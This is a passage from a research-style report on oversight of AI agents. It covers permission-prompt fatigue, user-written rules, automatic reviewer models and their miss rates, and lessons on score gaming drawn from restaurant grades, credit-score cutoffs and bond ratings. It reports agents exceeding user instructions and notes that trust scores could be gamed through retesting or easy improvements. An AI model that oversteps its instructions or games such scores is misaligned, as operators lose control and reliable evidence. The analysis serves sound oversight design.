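Software developers report similarly mixed habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

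Their attention also depends on what the agent asks to do. About 77 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers suggest that people may be much less careful in practice.

### Fewer prompts or better prompts

Letting users set permissions in advance can reduce prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

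One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven oversteps. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
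|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Oversteps approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Oversteps blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut prompts by about 40 per cent, but more oversteps got through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would have blocked every overstep without stopping any useful action, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

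It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so the groups did not answer exactly the same questions. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The main limitation is that sessions lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or data at risk. The results can show that fewer prompts do not automatically produce better answers, but they provide little evidence about fatigue after weeks of use.

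Better prompts would describe an action's effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It prompts the user about access to particular files instead of about commands. In 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.9 user responses per task without YoloFS and 0.4 with it, and succeeded about equally often. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needed only 0.4 even without YoloFS, because it runs most commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area where they need no approval.

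The experiment also included 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code saw a list of changed files after each command, and it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user still had to approve or reject them. A program played the user throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a person would have rejected them.

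So far, the largest measured gains have come from taking routine decisions away from people. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe 10,000 typical actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but a reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals, leaving three for a person to handle. The paper advises companies with too many mundane reviews to widen the sandbox for common safe work before teaching the reviewer to approve more.

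An automatic reviewer makes mistakes that the operator never sees. OpenAI's model missed about 10 per cent of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic's missed 17 per cent of real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewer had usually identified the danger in the cases it missed, but had misjudged whether the user had consented. Replacing an inattentive person with such a reviewer is probably an improvement, but Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who checks each action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

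None of these studies varied the number of prompts and their content separately, so it is unclear which matters more. The closest comparison is between Yan's first two groups. The first group saw every action, and 39 per cent of its prompts concerned an overstep. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, and 70 per cent of the prompts concerned an overstep. If false alarms were the main reason for careless approval, the second group should have refused more of the oversteps, but it refused slightly fewer. Both groups read the same descriptions of the actions, and people may also need to know why an action was flagged.

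## What happened when restaurants were given letter grades

A trust score may become less accurate once sales or permissions depend on it, because the people behind an agent then have a reason to raise the score whether or not the agent gets safer. Grades for agents are too new to show how much this matters, but some American cities have posted letter grades on restaurant doors for decades, and researchers have studied the results closely.

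### Los Angeles and the hospital figures

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card after every inspection, with an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. By the end of 1998, most restaurants had to display the card in the window.

In the best-known study of the change, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie report that average scores rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 in late 1998. Most of the increase came from new scoring rules, which added 8 points before the cards existed. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to the mandatory cards.

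Customers responded as well. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so the gap between an A and a B was about $13,000 in revenue.

With that much at stake, higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie found signs of leniency. The distribution of scores was a smooth curve before the grade cards, but afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90. They thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. They therefore turned to hospital admissions for evidence that did not come from inspectors.

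They compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, to account for any statewide trend, and with Los Angeles admissions for digestive illnesses that rarely come from food, to account for any general change in hospital use. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of the state. Los Angeles admissions for the other digestive illnesses rose by 2.9 per cent. A fuller analysis of the years 1995 to 1999 estimated that mandatory grade cards reduced foodborne admissions by 20 per cent.

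This result was influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates it reviewed. The three researchers had believed the result too. While planning a trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding county, they found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that the trial would have difficulty detecting even a 20 per cent fall. They went back to the Los Angeles data to see why the effect had been so clear there.

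Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer records showed a large salmonella outbreak, linked to contaminated eggs, that hit Southern California before Los Angeles began grading. Cases were already falling by 1998, and they fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

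| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Salmonella accounted for 61 per cent of the foodborne admissions in the original study. The outbreak largely missed Northern California, so there was no similar decline there afterwards. This made Los Angeles look exceptional compared with the whole state.

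Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test, which applies the same analysis to a place where nothing changed. They analyzed the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grade cards in 1998. Jin and Leslie's method showed a fall in admissions of about a quarter there, as large as the fall it showed for Los Angeles in the same data.

The method also wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, while letting their trends differ within it. Foodborne admissions fell by about 17 per cent in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 per cent in both. The shared trend averaged the fall and the rise outside Los Angeles, which hid most of the fall. With Southern California as the comparison, the method gives an apparent effect of about 24 per cent, which disappears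 when each type of illness is allowed its own trend.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline relative to the rest of California, but agree that it is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak seems a more likely explanation, because Salmonella cases began to fall years before the grade cards, they fell twice as steeply in Orange County as in Los Angeles in 1998, and Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

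Grading may still have affected health. In an earlier version of their paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017), Ho and colleagues note that better research designs cannot reliably detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But the hospital figures, which were the main independent evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens, no longer support that conclusion.

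### A grade that never varies and a score that doesn't predict

*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions outside Los Angeles County. It focused mainly on San Diego and New York, where the grades failed in opposite ways.

| | San Diego | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Grading since | 1947 | 2010 |
| Score needed for an A | 90 or more out of 100 | 13 or fewer violation points |
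| Restaurants that get an A | 99.9% | About 61% |
| Variation in scores explained by the previous score | About 25% | Less than 2% |

San Diego had 8,941 graded restaurants in November 2011. Eight had a B and none had a C, so the grades barely helped diners choose between them. The scores make it hard to believe that decades of grading had brought every restaurant up to the standard. Of all the establishments the county scored, 703 had exactly 90 points, the lowest score for an A, and two had 89. In 1980, an inspector told a newspaper that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but added, "I usually warn somebody at that point."

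Restaurants could also pay $142 an hour for a new inspection. Half of those that fell below 90 were back above it within a week, and nearly a quarter within a day. Too few restaurants paid for new inspections to explain the spike at 90, but the inspections made B grades even rarer.

San Diego's numerical scores still contained useful information about its restaurants, but the letter grades left out nearly all of it. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80 per cent chance of scoring at least 95 at its next inspection, compared with 47 per cent for a restaurant that had scored lower.

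New York's letters varied much more, but the scores behind them were poor predictors of later inspections. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2015) reports Ho's finding that earlier scores accounted for less than 2 per cent of later results. A diner who avoided a restaurant because of its B would therefore have had little reason to expect a cleaner kitchen elsewhere.

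Ho thinks that complicated inspection rules are a likely cause. New York's rules listed 60 critical and 38 general violations, most with several levels of severity. A restaurant received 8 points for two hot dishes below the required temperature and 9 points for three. The possible points added up to 1,286, compared with 100 in San Diego. Inspectors applied the rules very differently even before the city introduced letters. A 2009 audit covered 67 inspectors who had each done more than 100 inspections. The city supposedly assigned them to restaurants at random, but some gave an average score of 15 points and others 50, compared with 25 overall. The comparison with San Diego fits Ho's explanation but can't prove it, since the two cities differ in many other ways.

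New York also gave any restaurant that scored 14 points or more a second full inspection about a month later, and only the second score counted towards the grade. After a year, the city reported as a sign of improvement that 38 per cent of restaurants that first scored 14 to 27 points had earned an A the second time. Ho points out that 39 per cent of all restaurants had earned an A the first time. If every inspection gave an A at random 39 per cent of the time, reinspecting the restaurants that missed one would leave 63 per cent with an A, close to the real figure of 61 per cent. The grades were probably not that random, but an increase in As after repeated inspections is weak evidence that kitchens became cleaner.

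These repeat visits took up inspectors' time. Before 2010, a restaurant got a follow-up inspection if it scored 28 points, but the new system lowered the threshold to 14. Ho found that inspectors spent more time settling the grades of lower-risk restaurants and less on those that posed the greatest danger to health. He found no detectable reduction in foodborne illness in New York, although such illness is as hard to measure there as in Los Angeles.

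Officials can also inflate grades by lowering the score required for them. Louisville, Kentucky, required 93 points for an A until 2010. It lowered the requirement to 90 in January 2011 and to 85 that September. A restaurant with 86 points could therefore have gone from missing an A by seven points to earning one within a year, with no change in its score.

### How a cut-off distorts the score

A spike in scores just above a cut-off could come from inspectors or from restaurants that aim for exactly 90 points and stop there. To isolate the inspectors' part, Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, used 11 kinds of violation for which Los Angeles inspectors can deduct either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. If a restaurant has already lost 8 points, losing 2 more leaves it with 90 and an A, while losing 4 more leaves it with 88 and a B.

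Inspectors were 28 to 40 per cent more likely to choose the smaller deduction when that could give the restaurant a higher grade. This held even when the comparison was with cleaner restaurants, whose grades did not depend on the choice. Makofske estimates that manipulation raised the grade in 27 per cent of the inspections where the choice could affect it.

Evidence from Las Vegas suggests that inspectors left violations out altogether. A restaurant there gets an A if it has no more than 10 penalty points. Until 2013, critical violations carried 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. The health district then stopped assigning points for minor violations but still required inspectors to record them, so recording one could no longer affect the grade. *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (Makofske, 2022) compared the periods before and after this change.

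Once minor violations no longer carried a penalty, inspectors recorded more of them at restaurants that had more serious violations, as one would expect. Before 2013, the same pattern held for restaurants with up to 6 points from serious violations. But as restaurants approached the 10-point limit for an A, inspectors seemed to leave some out. Makofske estimates that inspectors omitted 38 to 39 per cent of minor violations at restaurants with 8 to 10 points from serious violations, and 90 per cent at restaurants with exactly 10, where a single minor violation would have meant a B and a fine.

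This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people have something to gain from its value. The people who distort the measure need not be the ones who gain most, as in Las Vegas, where inspectors changed the records and restaurants kept their As. A business can also raise its grade by improving only the things that count towards it. Leslie warns in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that health insurers with report cards might chase the best grade even if its criteria were wrong for them.

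Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so a measure can keep some of its value after it becomes a target. San Diego's scores still predicted later scores after more than 60 years of grading, and the clearest distortions in Las Vegas were close to the cut-offs. The damage therefore depends partly on how many cases fall near a cut-off and how much changes when they cross it.

Rules meant to prevent score manipulation can also create new thresholds that encourage it. In 2017, Los Angeles tried to reduce the bunching of scores at 90 by adding a 3-point penalty for restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. A restaurant with two 4-point violations and one 2-point violation had previously scored 90. Under the new rule it would score 87, or 92 if the inspector recorded one of the 4-point violations as a 2-point one. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, found that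 use of the smaller deduction rose by a relative 46 per cent where the new rule put a letter grade at stake.

Identifying the inspectors whose deductions depended most on the letter grade may not help much either, because they were generally the stricter ones. Others often chose the smaller deduction whatever the grade, so their records looked less suspicious but may have been less reliable overall.

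### The evidence in favour of grading

Restaurants seem to take grades seriously. Meltzer and colleagues found that the final inspection scores of New York restaurants improved by about 4 points, or 17 per cent, when grading began, and then by about a quarter of a point every three months. Scores at first inspections initially got slightly worse, so some of the early gain may reflect restaurants that cleaned up only for the second visit. But Wong and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that restaurants became much more likely to score in the A range at unannounced first inspections.

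All these results rely on scores from inspectors who knew a grade was at stake, and those scores could change at a later hearing. Restaurants with a B or C could display a "Grade Pending" card until the hearing, and hearings became much more likely to improve scores after grading began. The 4-point improvement is therefore good evidence that New York's restaurants got better at inspections, but weaker evidence that their food got safer.

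*What a Difference a Grade Makes* (Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 15,000 New York restaurants over 28 months. Restaurants with an A earned more and were less likely to close than those with a B, while those with a C earned less and were more likely to close. The study controlled for how well restaurants complied with food-safety rules, so the letter itself seems to have affected business. This gives restaurants equally strong reasons to clean their kitchens and to argue with inspectors.

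A warning reserved for the worst cases may avoid some of these problems. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and Yelp that posted hygiene scores on the review site. The scores reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others. Adding an alert to the pages of restaurants with poor scores and high-risk violations reduced intentions to buy by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. Inspectors might still be lenient near the cut-off for an alert, but most restaurants score too far from it for an extra point to make a difference.

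### What carries over to AI agents

A diner usually chooses a restaurant once, at the door, without being able to inspect the kitchen, whereas an operator can read an agent's profile and logs, test it on the company's own tasks, and withdraw a permission if something goes wrong. A crude letter grade is therefore less of a problem for an operator who looks further, and Ho's proposal to publish the full inspection data beside the letter would suit operators better than diners. The company can also check whether its highly graded agents fail less often. Without this check, it could rely for years on a score as uninformative as New York's restaurant grades.

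An agent's developer has incentives much closer to a restaurant owner's. Suppose an A on RiskRubric began at 90 and a developer's agent scored 88. If the score is a plain weighted average, the developer could reach 90 by gaining 10 points on Security or 12.5 points on any other pillar. The developer would be most tempted to make the easiest improvement, even if customers most needed a different one.

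Software is also easier to retest than a kitchen. If a noisy test gives an agent a 20 per cent chance of an A on each attempt, five attempts give it a 67 per cent chance of at least one A. A buyer who sees only the best result would learn little. Buyers may see only the grades that developers choose to publish. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that when Maricopa County in Arizona made restaurant grades voluntary, only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a grade online.

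Automatic tests remove one cause of the spike at 90, which is an inspector's sympathy for a business one point short of an A. But some agent scores depend on people. In AWS's design, one more rejection by an operator could demote an agent near the bottom of its tier, and the operator might then have to approve every high-risk action by hand. An operator who wants to avoid that work has a reason to let a doubtful action through, much as a Las Vegas inspector had a reason to leave out a minor violation.

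A high score can also reduce the evidence available for later scores. New York inspected restaurants with an A about once a year and the others more often. AWS's top tier similarly replaces advance approval with later audits, so an agent that gets worse after promotion may keep its score until an audit finds the problem.

Hood's draft avoids one weakness of restaurant grades, because each organisation that receives an agent's score sets its own threshold. A developer who doesn't know whether customers require 0.70, 0.75 or 0.80 has no single threshold to aim for and gains something from every improvement. That advantage would disappear if most customers copied the same threshold or relied on the same popular letter grade.

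## What happened when lenders and investors relied on scores and ratings

American mortgage lenders came to use a credit score of 620 as a common threshold. Economists have studied whether lenders checked borrowers above it less carefully and, if so, what that cost. Credit scores are easier to study than trust scores for AI agents because researchers can eventually see which borrowers repaid.

### The line at 620

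The FICO (Fair Isaac Corporation) score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to have a credit problem, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Most scores fall between 500 and 800, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The formula uses a person's credit history, including current debts, but not income or assets. Hood's trust score copies the idea of a credit bureau but has no specified outcome to predict.

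A careful loan officer might also ask how secure the borrower's job is or whether the appraiser has overvalued the house. Economists call this "soft" information, because it is hard to prove to anyone else, and call a credit score "hard" information. The difference became important as lenders sold more of their loans. In securitisation, investors buy bundles of loans and take the losses when borrowers default. Lenders securitised less than 30 per cent of subprime lending (higher-cost loans to riskier borrowers) in 1995 and more than 80 per cent in 2006.

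*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620, using data on more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold to investors. Someone who scores 621 is almost the same risk as someone who scores 619, so their loans should perform almost equally well.

The main result concerns low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income and sometimes none of their assets. There were more than twice as many of these loans just above a score of 620 as just below. Although their borrowers had slightly better scores, the loans just above 620 also defaulted more often within two years, with about 5 to 12 extra defaults per 1,000 loans, compared with an average of 50 per 1,000.

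Keys and colleagues think that investors bought loans more readily when the borrower's credit score was above 620. A lender that expects to sell a loan has little reason to pay for soft information, which investors cannot see. Loans with full documentation fit this explanation. They had a similar cutoff at 600, with twice as many loans just above it as just below it, but the two groups had no significant difference in defaults. The documents in the file already covered much of what a careful lender would have asked.

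### A rival explanation

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that the line came from instructions to lenders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had studied how FICO scores relate to defaults. In 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to lenders to tell them how closely to examine each applicant:

| FICO score | Review |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | Basic: confirm that the borrower is willing to repay |
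| 620 to 660 | Comprehensive: examine the whole credit history |
| Below 620 | Cautious: examine it in particular detail, and treat the score as a strong sign against the loan |

Fannie Mae soon set similar rules. Both companies also built the cut-offs into the software that most lenders used to assess applications. An applicant with a score of 620 was therefore more likely to get automatic approval than one with 619. The second applicant's file was more likely to go to a person. Neither company refused to buy loans below 620.

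Bubb and Kaufman tested the two explanations with data that included the loans lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. The first study could not measure that share because its main data contained only sold loans. For example, if a lender sells 80 of the 100 loans it makes just below 620 and 160 of the 200 it makes just above, the number of sold loans doubles, but the share sold is 80 per cent on both sides.

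The two sides argued for years. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), three of the original economists maintain that securitisation did affect how lenders screened low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and how long they took to sell. They had objected that Bubb and Kaufman's figures mixed these loans with loans from a separate market, in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the buyers.

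Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, reply that the markets overlapped, since 18 per cent of the loans in their main sample moved between the two kinds of buyer. They also found that defaults jumped but the share of loans sold did not among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, among loans too large for those companies to buy, and among loans from 2008 and 2009, when the private market had collapsed. Using data from a single lender, their opponents had estimated that at a score of 620 the share sold rose by 1.7 percentage points, from more than 90 per cent, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12 per cent. Such a small change in sales seems unlikely to have caused such a large change in defaults.

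Another test used laws against predatory lending in New Jersey and Georgia. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans at a score of 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and returned afterwards. They attribute this to the laws making loans harder to sell. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

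Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the 620 line seems stronger, because it fits both the written instructions and the jumps in places where loans were no easier to sell. It shows that the line is a poor way to measure how securitisation affected lenders' care, but not that securitisation had no effect. Both sides accept that lenders screened applicants less carefully just above 620 and that more of those loans defaulted. They disagree about whether lenders did so because they could pass on the losses or because they were following a rule about where to spend their effort.

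### When it makes sense to stop checking

Higher defaults above a line do not prove that the line is a mistake. Bubb and Kaufman show this with a simple model. A check costs *c* per dollar lent and catches a future defaulter with probability *s*. The lender loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. If *x* is the share of borrowers at a given score who would repay, checking is worthwhile when:

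(1 − *x*) × *s* > *c*

Suppose a check costs $1,000 on a $100,000 loan and catches one future defaulter in five. The check is worthwhile only if more than 5 per cent of applicants would default. If a lender skips the checks for 1,000 applicants at that threshold, it makes 1,000 loans and 50, or 5 per cent, fail. If it checks them all, it catches 10 defaulters and makes 990 loans, of which 40, or about 4 per cent, fail. Loans just on the unchecked side of the threshold therefore default about a quarter more often than those just on the checked side. The lender still comes out even, because the checks cost $1 million and prevent $1 million in losses.

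Similarly, if a company stopped reviewing the actions of agents above a trust-score threshold, agents just above it would probably fail more often than agents just below it, even if the company had put the threshold in the right place. To judge the threshold, the company would have to compare the cost of the extra failures with the cost of the reviews it skipped.

A lender has less reason to check applicants when someone else bears part of the loss. If the lender in the example bore only a tenth of it, checking would save it money only if more than half of applicants would default. A team that decides how much freedom an agent gets has a similar reason to check too little when customers or another department suffer from the agent's mistakes. Keys and colleagues may be right about this incentive even if they are wrong about the origin of the 620 line.

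### A model that failed when lenders changed

The 620 studies compare borrowers above and below that score, while Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) compare time periods in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. They fitted a statistical model to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans. The model used only hard information, such as FICO scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They then used it to predict defaults on loans made from 2001 onwards.

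The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors grew as securitisation increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments and little documentation, for whom soft information would have been most useful. A similar model, fitted to part of the earlier period and tested on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, had an average error of about zero, so the method worked while lenders behaved as they had before.

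Rajan and colleagues argue that the borrowers who got loans at a given score changed. In the 1990s, someone who got a loan with a score of 620 had often also satisfied a loan officer. Later, the score alone was more often enough. In the example above, a model fitted to checked loans would predict that 4 per cent of borrowers at the line default. Once the checks stopped, 5 per cent would default, although the formula for the score had not changed. Economists call this kind of problem the Lucas critique, which holds that a statistical relationship may break down when people change the behaviour that produced it.

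FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997, but almost 50 per cent by 2006, so lenders were apparently making less use of other information.

Falling house prices don't seem to fully explain the model's error, because it also predicted too few defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, when prices were rising. In a stricter test, Rajan and colleagues kept refitting the model to recent loans and included later changes in house prices, and about half of the error remained. Nobody observed the soft information directly, so its loss is inferred, and some of the remaining error may have other causes.

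A company could make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong, and operators stop 15 of those. The accounts show five bad payments, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. If the company assumes this is the agent's own failure rate and removes the operators, the rate will rise to 2 per cent. A score based only on recorded losses would give the agent credit for the operators' work. AWS's design partly avoids this problem because each rejected action lowers the agent's safety figure, even though the action was stopped before it did any harm.

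### Removing human review with little harm

The best evidence that professionals can safely do less checking comes from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US agency that insures mortgages. Its software sorts applications into "accept" and "refer", and a person must review every referred case. From 2013, the software had to refer all applicants with both a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43 per cent of income. Reviewers collected more documents and could ask borrowers to explain problems, which sometimes took weeks. In August 2016, the FHA dropped the 2013 rule and let the software accept such applicants without human review.

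*Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, by Gao, Yi and Zhang, found that 8 to 9 per cent of loans to low-score borrowers went to people above the 43 per cent limit before the change. Five months afterwards, the share was nearly 37 per cent. The change increased the number of loans to low-score borrowers by 10.3 per cent.

Delinquency, meaning falling 90 days behind within two years, did not rise significantly for comparable loans. About 14 per cent of low-score borrowers with high debts became delinquent, so the lack of a significant rise was not because almost everyone repaid. Gao and colleagues also found no increase over three to five years or in the counties where unemployment had worsened most.

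The programme as a whole became slightly riskier because it now included more high-debt borrowers. Gao and colleagues estimate that average delinquency rose by 1.61 per cent in relative terms, for example from 6 per cent to about 6.1 per cent. Covering the increase would cost about $18 a year on a $100,000 loan.

In a notice to lenders, however, the FHA (2019) said that removing the rule had contributed to a significant increase in higher-risk loans, and it sent some applications back to manual review. The two findings can both be true because human review had done little to separate good applicants from bad ones with the same scores and debts, but the requirement had kept many risky applicants out altogether.

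Delinquency rates most likely held steady because the software already had most of the useful information. It used more than a hundred items, including income, which FICO scores omit. This fits Dawes's finding that people add little when they work from the same facts as a formula. Manual review may also have made lenders too cautious, because the FHA could hold them liable for mistakes in loans that later defaulted, and approval by the agency's software felt safer. Lending to low-score borrowers grew by 16 per cent at banks and 11 per cent at other lenders, which Gao and colleagues think had less to fear from regulators.

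Lenders still lost money when borrowers defaulted. In 2013, servicing a delinquent loan cost an average of $2,357 a year, compared with $156 for a loan in good standing. Subprime lenders that sold their loans, though, often had much less to lose.

The study supports letting software automatically approve an agent's actions if it examines each one in detail and a person reviews the doubtful cases. It provides much less evidence about approval based on an agent's general trust score, because the FHA's software evaluated the particular loan, borrower and house.

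The number of loans grew by about 11 per cent among white borrowers but only about 1 per cent among Black borrowers. Gao and colleagues attribute roughly a third of this gap to lenders' approvals and the rest to differences in demand.

### The same rules everywhere

Shared software can also make organisations' mistakes more alike. In *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) compared the first lenders to adopt Freddie Mac's system in the 1990s with the first to adopt Fannie Mae's. Fannie Mae's first system automated its existing rules, while Freddie Mac's applied new statistical rules that let many people borrow more. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the new rules from the effect of automation.

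The systems cut the time from application to closing by only about two days. The new rules mattered far more, and lenders that adopted them made 17 per cent more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. House prices rose faster where these lenders had a larger share of the market. A share 4.4 percentage points larger raised prices by 1.8 per cent by 1996 and 3.9 per cent by 2000. Lending and house prices also began to move more closely together across counties.

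If thousands of companies used the same trust score to set permissions, one change to its formula could give agents new powers in all of them at once. A correction would spread just as quickly, which helps if the scorer finds its own errors. But when each company sets its own rules, they are less likely to all make a bad decision at the same time. Hood's draft lets companies choose their own thresholds, but this gives little protection if the score itself is wrong.

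### What bond ratings leave out

Bond ratings are much more like letter grades than FICO scores are. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's use about two dozen grades to summarise how likely a company or government is to repay its debts.

In 1982, Moody's split most of its letter grades into three, so that a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Because the borrowers' finances had not changed, the split gave researchers a natural test of what the coarser grades had hidden. Kliger and Sarig, in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (2000), found that bond prices rose when the finer grade was better than investors expected and fell when it was worse. The companies' share prices moved the other way, and the total value of each company did not detectably change.

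Professional investors used the extra detail once they had it. They had not fully worked it out for themselves before, even though they had money at stake and could read the companies' accounts. This doesn't prove that the old letter grades had made them careless, because Moody's may have known things the investors could not find out.

Coarse ratings can still have benefits. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, describe a market with good, middling and bad companies. Suppose a project costs $100 and returns $150 if it succeeds. A good company succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A middling one succeeds 50 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if it puts $9 worth of effort into making the project safer.

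With exact ratings, investors who expected that effort would ask a middling company to repay $125. The effort would then gain the company only 30 per cent of the remaining $25, or $7.50, so it would not make the effort, and investors would refuse to lend. If the agency gives good and middling companies the same grade, and there are equal numbers of each, investors ask both to repay about $118. The effort is now worth about $9.70 to a middling company, so it makes the effort and gets its loan. Good companies repay more than the $111 they would have owed with exact ratings.

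The argument depends on a grade changing what the rated company does. It might apply to a developer that needs sales to pay for safety work, but not to an operator deciding whether to stop a running agent.

### Who pays, and what the grade triggers

In the same model, companies pay for their own ratings, as is common for real bonds, but they pay only if the grade will help them borrow. The agency therefore earns more when more companies get grades that help them borrow. Biswas and colleagues find that this can lead the agency to choose coarse grades even when middling companies make no effort to become safer. Competition can push agencies towards more precise ratings, but that is an improvement only in some conditions.

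Their model assumes that grades are right on average, but other economists have studied ratings that are too high on average. An agency that depends on fees from the companies it rates has a reason to be generous, since a disappointed customer can go to another agency. A company that developers paid to score their AI agents would have the same incentive. RiskRubric's scanner companies will have to disclose when they score their own products, but a fee from another developer would also create a conflict of interest. Buyers therefore have reason to ask whether the scorer is paid the same whatever grade it gives.

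Ratings are riskier when rules give them automatic effects. Before the financial crisis, American regulations used ratings to limit, among other things, what money-market funds could buy. Many highly rated mortgage securities then proved much riskier than their grades implied. An index linked to top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45 per cent in the eight months from July 2007, according to Rajan and colleagues. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's changed its model to predict about 60 per cent more defaults on loans with no documentation.

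The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and use other standards of creditworthiness. This was meant to make investors judge for themselves. They could still consult ratings, but a good grade was no longer supposed to satisfy a federal rule by itself. The Act also required companies that securitise mortgages, or the original lenders, to keep 5 per cent of the risk. They would then lose money on bad loans, which was meant to give lenders a reason to check the loans they made.

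A company that lets every agent scoring above 90 pay invoices without approval has a similar rule. If an agent's score is wrong, it can still pay invoices without an operator's agreement. Removing the score from the rule would return the decision to a person, but it could also bring back thousands of routine approvals that operators handle badly. The FHA took a middle course in 2019. It kept automatic approval for most applicants but sent those with the riskiest combinations of low credit scores and high debts back to human reviewers.

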